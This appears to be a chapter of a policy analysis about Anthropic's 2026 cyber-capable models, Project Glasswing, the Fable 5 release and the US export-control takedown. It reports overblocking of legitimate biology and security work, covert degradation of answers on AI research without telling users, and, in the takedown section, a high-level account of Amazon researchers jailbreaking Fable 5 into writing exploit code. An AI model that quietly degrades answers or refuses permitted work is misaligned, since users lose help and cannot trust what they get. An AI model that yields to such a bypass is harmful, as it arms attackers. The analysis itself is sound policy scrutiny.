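By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

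Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with less impressive results. The scan flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

The number was low partly because maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But patching was also slow because a person has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists, write a report, and then design and test a patch. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

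### The precautionary argument

The case for withholding Mythos Preview has four steps:

1. The harm could be grave, and some of it would be permanent. Anthropic warned of attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids. If it released the model and later withdrew it, attackers would keep the exploits they had built and the records they had stolen.
2. Nobody could put reliable odds on this harm, because nobody had yet released a model with these skills.
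3. A developer can reverse a decision to withhold, whereas it cannot fully reverse a release.
4. Defenders can use the delay to repair software before attackers get an equivalent model.

An essay in Lawfare argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for the maximin rule, under which a policymaker who cannot estimate the odds of a catastrophe chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, names AI as a possible case of this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities.

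In the earlier table of release options, withholding is the best choice under maximin because it never scores below zero, while even vetted access could lose 20 units. This result depends entirely on the assumption that withholding has no downside, which Sunstein disputes in his best-known objection.

### Sunstein's objection

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) accepts a weak form of precaution, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act. It criticizes the strong form, which demands strict control of any activity that might be dangerous, even on speculative evidence, until its proponents show that it is safe. Sunstein argues that the strong form gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also leaves some people to die waiting for good ones. Banning nuclear power may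 mean burning more coal. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) concludes that the strong form forbids inaction as well as action.

Withholding Mythos Preview denied defenders outside the programme a tool that would have found flaws in their systems, and those flaws stayed open to anyone who discovered them by other means. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but after June only about 200 organisations had this one. Suppose that, in the worst case, flaws left open cause 50 units of harm under withholding and 20 under vetted access. Adding the 20 units already counted against vetted access brings its total to −40, against −50 for withholding, so maximin favours vetted access. Maximin can therefore favour either option, depending on which harms the analyst counts.

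The objection is weaker here than it is for medicines. Defenders still had public models, which Carlini and colleagues thought could find many hundreds of flaws for a company that had never used such tools. The public mainly lost the ability to build exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Maintainers of open-source software were also receiving more reports than they could handle, so thousands more people searching for flaws would mostly have added to the backlog.

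The second of these facts doesn't apply to a company that repairs its own code. Anthropic reported that business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the open-source maintainers had patched. A mid-sized software company with its own engineers could have put Mythos Preview to good use, so withholding it was a real loss.

Sunstein leaves room for precaution and recommends weighing the risks on both sides, with careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. By that test, a short delay in April 2026 looks justified if defenders used the time.

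### How much a head start is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and each causes one unit of harm a month once attackers have the model. If the developer releases the model to everyone now, defenders fix 100 flaws a month, and the total harm is 1,000 + 900 + … + 100 = 5,500 units. Suppose instead that only selected partners get the model and fix 50 flaws a month, and that a rival releases an equivalent after eight months. By then 600 flaws remain, and the total harm is 600 + 500 + … + 100 = 2,100 units.

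The head start prevents 3,400 units of harm, so withholding is worthwhile if the model's other benefits over those eight months are worth less than that. If the partners fix nothing, withholding only delays the full 5,500 units of harm by eight months.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. This prediction weakens the case for withholding the model, because a delay would prevent less harm. It also strengthens the case for giving defenders the model first, since attackers would get an equivalent whatever Anthropic did.

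The window before rivals matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills may have been shorter than Anthropic expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, noted in spring that rival models were already reported to have similar skills. OpenAI soon set up its own access programmes for security professionals, and the open-weight models that Hacktron tested were only slightly worse than the best closed ones at finding flaws.

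Publishing a patch also carries a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Once attackers have such a model, a patch protects only people who install it quickly, and a hospital that updates every few months could be less safe after a flaw is published than before. Withholding the model limited this danger while the restriction lasted. The UK AI Security Institute recommends basic measures such as regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, which help even without the newest models.

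### Objections to how Anthropic chose its partners

Many critics accepted that the model was dangerous but objected to Anthropic's choice of who could use it. The magazine Persuasion (2026) describes Project Glasswing as a private consortium of handpicked partners such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. These companies are among the richest in the world and could secure their products months before smaller competitors.

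Anthropic chose partners by how many people depend on their software, so part of the benefit reaches customers outside the programme. Because the terms allowed only security work, partners could not use the model to build new products faster. The June expansion also added industries and countries mostly missing from the first group. These are reasonable answers to concerns about unfairness in a programme lasting a few months. They are less convincing for a small software maker whose customers also need protection, and the unfairness grows the longer the restriction lasts. In October, Anthropic moved the partners into a larger, three-tier access programme to which any security team could apply.

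The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* extends the complaint to countries. It argues that access restrictions affect democratic accountability as well as safety, and that countries relying on American models could lose access to them whenever the US government decides.

Other critics suspected a publicity stunt, as many academics had with GPT-2. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic released few details and asked people to trust it. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, although the two searches covered different versions of Firefox and may have differed in effort. Anthropic worried mainly about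 exploits, where the measured gap was much larger. Schneier's objection to the secrecy was stronger in May than it is now. Anthropic had published digital fingerprints of its findings so that outsiders could later check that it had not invented them afterwards, but nobody can tell from a fingerprint whether a flaw is serious. By November it had revealed the details of many of the flaws.

The objection about private power is the hardest to answer. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model and no government could have stopped it from releasing it. Anthropic did give the model to outside testers, including government organisations, contrary to Persuasion's claim that no independent body evaluated it, but none of the testers had a say in the decision. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members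 from business and government, might eventually run such projects. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the decision "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary", and little in current law would make the next developer do the same.

### How defenders used the time

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) recorded the May figures.

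| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws would take nearly four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix and some reports will turn out to be mistaken, since more than half went out without an outside check. Still, only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch after almost seven months. If the partners in the invented example had fixed 12% of the flaws, the head start would have saved 1,180 units instead of 3,400.

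VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted only 217 fixes, but that figure comes from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and VulnCheck's own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck also argues that the danger was overstated because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. This is weak evidence, since finding and fixing a flaw first is meant to keep attackers from using it.

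VulnCheck has better evidence on quality. By November, about 1,650 findings had turned out to be duplicates, and in September VulnCheck had found 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them. The model's severity ratings were unreliable too. At launch, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But Help Net Security reported figures from Echo, a software supply chain company, that covered 27 published flaws. Independent scores and the maintainers' own assessments differed from the model's in 14 of them, and only one of the model's eight "critical" ratings was upheld. Maintainers know how people use their software, which the model could not easily learn from the code.

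In October, Anthropic launched a free scanning service for projects that sign up, leaving more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

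The company had foreseen this problem and listed patching in its launch announcement among the practices that would have to change. But it set aside 25 times as much for usage credits as for donations to open-source groups. Partners could use the credits to find flaws and write patches, though the credits did not pay volunteers to review the reported flaws or the patches.

Anthropic caused only part of the overload. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the Linux security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. At least five industry coalitions formed in response,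 and in July the US government started a programme to build a national clearinghouse for flaws. These efforts began well after April, so they used only part of the head start.

Large companies that fix their own software seem to have used the time well, judging by the evidence they and Anthropic have published. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and Oracle fixed flaws several times faster than before. Volunteer-run projects gained much less. Nobody has measured whether either group suffered fewer attacks as a result.

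By October, Anthropic was arguing that hunting for individual flaws scales poorly and never guarantees security. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes its alternative of closing off code that outsiders don't need to reach. This protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it may need fewer patches. After Anthropic reported needlessly exposed code to the maintainers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, they made about 20% of its code unreachable to anyone who had not logged in.

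## Claude Fable 5, released with whole subjects blocked

In April 2026 Anthropic said it could not release a model like Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards that were both strong and precise. On 9 June it released a slightly more capable model with safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were not precise. The same trained model went to the vetted partners of Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 sits behind classifiers that at launch blocked most work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, whether or not it was harmful. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would be affected.

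### Handing blocked requests to a weaker model

Anthropic built new classifiers for three areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover offensive work in general as well as the writing of exploits. With them switched on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of hacking skill.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. The new ones blocked most requests on either subject.
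- **Distillation.** Anthropic had caught large-scale attempts to copy its models by training others on their answers, and it feared that imitators would release similar abilities without safeguards.

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, another model answers it and the user sees a notice naming that model. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship, so users whose requests were flagged still got the help available the day before. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, software developers who connect to the model directly receive only a reason for the refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have set up a fallback.

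Early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Like any average refusal rate, that figure could be true even if nearly every biologist were blocked, as long as biology made up only a few percent of sessions.

Anthropic accepted the false positives to make the safeguards more robust. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking them in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect. For this purpose, it now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that a US government order led Anthropic to take both models offline three days after the launch, and that it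 has since tightened the cybersecurity classifier.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also restricted help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Users got no notice or fallback here. The day after launch, Willison (2026) highlighted the system card's statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and lightly retraining it. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

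Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical limits would hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

Researchers were furious. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work on machine learning without telling the user. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in Futurism, took the message to be that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. On 10 June, one day after the launch, Anthropic promised to make the limits visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong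 tradeoff". Flagged machine-learning requests now fall back to an Opus model and the user is notified, as in biology.

The critics' point, as Fortune (2026) put it, was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. A hidden loss of quality is usually worse than a refusal, because the user acts on the bad answer and can end up worse off than with no answer. A researcher who sees a refusal can try another model within minutes, but one who gets a deliberately weakened plan for a training run may spend weeks and a large computing budget on it, then conclude that the idea was bad.

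Hidden limits also make the classifier's mistakes hard to correct. Biologists complained about Fable 5's blocks because they could see them, and Anthropic revised the filter. People who don't know a filter has affected their answers can't complain about it, so the developer doesn't learn how much legitimate work it is spoiling. Even users the limits never affected have reason to distrust every poor answer in the area. And even when hidden limits do no practical harm, the company misrepresents what it is selling, which it doesn't do when it openly declines a request.

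A serious argument for concealing a limit is that it may be harder to get around, because an attacker who sees a notice knows the last attempt failed and can change the wording. But this argument applies with more force to biological weapons, where Anthropic used visible notices from the start. Anthropic did describe the hidden limits in the system card, but the card ran to 319 pages, and readers could not learn from it which of their own answers were affected.

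After Anthropic made the limits visible, people still disagreed about whether it should have them at all. Willison welcomed the change but would drop these refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. Jeremy Howard suggested reversing the rule, so that everyone except the lab with the best model could use that model for frontier AI work. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to refuse to help rivals, even if some are commercial, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limits.

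Mowshowitz seems right about the concealment. But the remaining limit needs more outside evidence to justify it as a safety measure than the biology block does, because a company benefits from slowing its competitors, whereas blocking biologists loses Anthropic paying customers. One heading in the system card still refers to "competitive use safeguards".

### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology

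Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

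The old, narrow classifiers suited the lower threshold, because novices trying to make a known weapon have to ask about that weapon. But an expert team developing something new would ask questions that look like ordinary research. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of topics was enough, so it widened the block well beyond what its policy's thresholds required.

Two of the tests behind this decision involved beneficial work. In one, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

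The other was a 16-hour exercise in protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

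Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence about the higher threshold, but the exercise involved only six teams. If all the teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. Even a tie between generalists and specialists, though, would suggest that the model had made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. The exercise is equally good evidence of the benefit that the block took away from ordinary biologists, since the model helped them defend a food crop.

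Anthropic later explained that it had knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a better filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. A simple calculation supports this choice. Suppose Fable 5 offers 100 units of benefit a year beyond older models, 15 of them in biology and chemistry. Holding the whole model back for two months would lose about 17 units. Releasing it with those subjects blocked would lose 2.5 units over the same period, all of which would also be lost by waiting.

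The argument weakens over time, because once most customers have the model, the developer has less commercial reason to hurry to give access to the minority who don't. Anthropic fixed the filter for patients and students in 59 days, but research biologists had to wait longer.

### Rewriting the biology classifier

In June, an anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the launch filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist thought that a past interest in biology might be enough for the system to refuse everything a user asked.

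Anthropic could have reduced these false positives by raising the classifier's threshold, but that works badly when the classifier scores harmless questions as more dangerous than harmful ones. Suppose it gives a patient's question about liver test results a score of 0.7 and a disguised question about a poison 0.6. Any threshold that allows the patient's question also allows the one about poison. The developer has to retrain the classifier to score the poison question higher.

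Anthropic therefore spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The update went live on 7 August, and in Anthropic's tests it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

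Anthropic had set a very wide safety margin at launch, and some of the improvement came from narrowing it. Users can now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare workers can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5.

The 85% figure therefore doesn't show how many of researchers' requests were unblocked. If patients, students and clinicians had sent 850 of every 1,000 blocked requests, and professional scientists the other 150, Anthropic could have reached 85% by unblocking all of the first group's requests and none of the scientists'. The announcement also did not give a figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier catches, so outsiders could not tell whether its precision had reduced safety.

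### Claude Opus 5 and its successor

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released within two months of Fable 5, blocks much less. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* compares the two models on an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, built from nine tests of economically useful work.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests fell back at launch | No fallback |
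| Cybersecurity | Broad fallback | Fallback mainly for attacks; scanning code for flaws allowed |
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $10 / $50 | $5 / $25 |
| Index score | 60 | 61 |
| Average cost per task on the index | $2.75 | $2.03 |
| Anthropic keeps customers' data | 30 days | Not required |

Opus 5 makes things up more often than Fable 5 and recalls facts less well, but it is as good for most work and cheaper. Anthropic could release it with fewer blocks because it judged Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and had kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training. In the formal model described earlier, Anthropic had lowered H, the harm an unguarded release would add, so it had to give up less of the benefit to safeguards.

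This approach may not work for long. Mythos Preview had become good at hacking without being trained specifically for it, and a line of models that keeps improving will probably reach the dangerous level anyway. Anthropic brought the blocks back with the next Opus model, Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, an update to Fable 5 from around the start of September.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by a microbial genomics researcher, describes the effect. The researcher's colleague, an expert molecular biologist, asked several models to research a method of removing human cells from patient samples so that a laboratory can read the germs' DNA. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and the colleague scored its report 75%. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their best settings, and DeepSeek's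 answer cost five cents. This was one question with one judge, but it suggests that blocked specialists will turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face's staff did.

SecureBio has measured Opus 5.5 more systematically with its BioTIER benchmark. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the model answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Anthropic had evidently improved the filter again, and this time an outside group could confirm that the gain did not come from letting dangerous requests through.

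The level is still very low, well below that of the strictest model in SecureBio's original study. Because many of the prompts are close to dangerous topics, 56.7% understates how often Opus 5.5 helps with everyday biology. But SecureBio's experts think any member of the public should be able to ask these questions.

### Checking who the scientist is

Anthropic's answer for professional researchers was vetted access. At the June launch, it promised that some biomedical researchers could join a programme "in the coming weeks". By 27 August, eleven weeks later, it had enrolled the first participants, and it wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. By November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for the newest Mythos model through what Anthropic now called the Life Sciences Verification Program.

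The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with looser safeguards for biology. This is more cautious than the June plan, which was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether for a small number of researchers. Keeping some safeguards makes sense in a larger programme, because a vetted laboratory can still have a dishonest member or have a password stolen.

Verifying that someone is a scientist is easier than deciding what they should be able to do with a model. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories. It verified the head of each laboratory, who could then add colleagues. Members could still use only Opus-class models for work in biology and chemistry. Verifying only the head of a laboratory is enough to grant a discount, but not to give everyone there access to a model that might help design a virus.

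Stricter checks leave more people out. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A university with a biosafety office can meet the access conditions fairly easily, but a doctoral student with an equally good project at a poorer university may have no institution able to apply.

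### Whether biologists got the model

Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, including biologists, but whether it was effectively released to them depends on what they wanted to use it for.

The best case for releasing Fable 5 with these blocks is that biologists spend most of their working day on things other than virology, such as writing code, analysing data and drafting grant applications, and Fable 5 can do much of that. For the rest, Opus 5 gave a good answer instead of a refusal. Biologists were also no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model, and the release gave Anthropic experience with its classifiers that it then used to narrow them. Anthropic's own benchmarks from November suggest that the safeguards now hinder science only slightly on average. On a test of agentic scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

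The case against this kind of release is that it denies professionals help with the work specific to their field. A virologist can use Fable 5 to draft emails but not for virology. Anthropic itself wrote in August that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The November benchmarks give a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2. The marketing made the gap more irritating. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic had promoted Fable 5's abilities in drug discovery while sending biological questions to an older model.

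The second answer is more accurate. Anthropic released Fable 5 to programmers, lawyers and, after August, patients, but withheld it from research biologists, some of whom later got vetted access to its twin. The benefit to everyone else can't justify the decision about biologists, so that decision needs a separate reason. Suppose professional biology would provide 12 of the model's 100 units of yearly benefit, and the verification programme reaches researchers who account for a quarter of that. The block then loses 9 units of benefit a year, and Anthropic should keep it only if it prevents more than 9 units of harm a year.

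Cremieux's anonymous biologist doubts that it does. The biologist argues that Anthropic has not shown that its models enable mass murder more than other technologies do, and that Chinese models will offer the same abilities in under a year. The biologist also argues that slow physical experiments, rather than a shortage of intelligence, hold biology back. If so, AI helps a weapons team less, but blocking it also hinders drug researchers less.

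Anthropic decides which biologists may use its best model while becoming their competitor, which complicates the judgement. It uses the unrestricted model, Mythos 5, in its own biology research, and reported at launch that the model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its protein experts. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story, reports that the company has announced plans for early-stage drug research and bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million. A spokesperson denied that its new laboratory is specifically for drug discovery. None of this shows that the safety concern is a pretext, and Anthropic has been adding outside scientists to its programme.

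That makes independent evidence of the danger more important, but outsiders have seen little of it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess several other risks. It disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons, even though its own assessment of those risks relied largely on subjective evidence and it was less confident in the result than before.

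## The US order of June 2026 that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its general release. It did so because of a reported jailbreak in cybersecurity, a field in which Anthropic had blocked most work at launch.

The department put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, rather than ordering a shutdown. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the first days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers the models' return.

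| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards; at least five other companies also call by the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, by its account |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm | The export control letter arrives; users lose access by about 10 pm |
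| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general release |

### The evidence on each side

Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable 5 days before its launch, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

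*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks's account that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Sacks says Amodei refused. Anthropic says officials never gave it details of the threat. Amodei did know roughly what worried them, because he argued on calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. He may not have known about a second concern. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

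Amazon's report stayed private, but Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Mowshowitz reprinted her account of it in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Amazon's researchers had tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to help, but did so when the researchers changed their approach. Moussouris thought the results did not come close to justifying export controls.

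When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the reported flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By the marginal-risk reasoning OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss, the reported output added almost no harm.

This is good evidence about the output but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. The flaws were easy enough for Haiku to exploit, so they don't show whether the same technique would have let someone use Fable 5's rarer skills on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those skills. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily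 strong". The Commerce Department imposed the controls, so CAISI's opinion carries considerable weight, even secondhand. But safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

Anthropic's first account was also more reassuring than its second. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor, already known flaws and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit writing, so a safeguard had failed, though on an easy case.

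The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted. A later analysis of the letter, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds, a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both depend on treating a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review also casts doubt on the theory. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

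### What Anthropic gave up to get Fable 5 back

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

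This is a strange trade-off, because flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Suppose users send 10 million coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags one more in every 500. Each day, 20,000 more harmless requests would go to a weaker model, to block help that the weaker model can probably give anyway. In the formal model, d rises and s barely changes. The classifier is justified as a safeguard only if the technique would have worked on harder targets, which nobody has shown. It was clearly worthwhile for Anthropic as a condition of getting the model back.

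In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks itself, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". The Straits Times quotes the letter in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic says it will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

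### Grading a jailbreak

In June there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in July. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it.

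The draft can be applied to Amazon's bypass from what is known about it:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | None, if weaker models produce the same results |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, with exploit code for one |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attack then takes | Simple to use, though the researchers needed several manual steps to get working scripts |
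| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | High, since the press soon described it |

Under the draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain (the first row) is level 0, and reviewers don't score the other criteria, so Amazon's bypass would have needed no emergency response.

Anthropic designed this test after the event and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, it is hard to see how a sensible scale could rate the bypass as severe on the public evidence. The rule that stops the scoring at zero is riskier in other cases, because it relies on testers having tried the technique on difficult targets, not just those in the original report.

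The baseline also changes over time. The draft gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A zero makes sense for one old flaw, but the score for a dangerous skill also falls as rival models catch up, which brings back the boiling-frog problem.

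*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed four criteria a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. Two of them, universality and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and a third is how dangerous the unlocked content is. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent working by itself for hours. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent, though depth matters a great deal for a model whose main danger is running whole attacks. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, whereas in June Anthropic did the published comparison on its own product.

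### Customers and security teams

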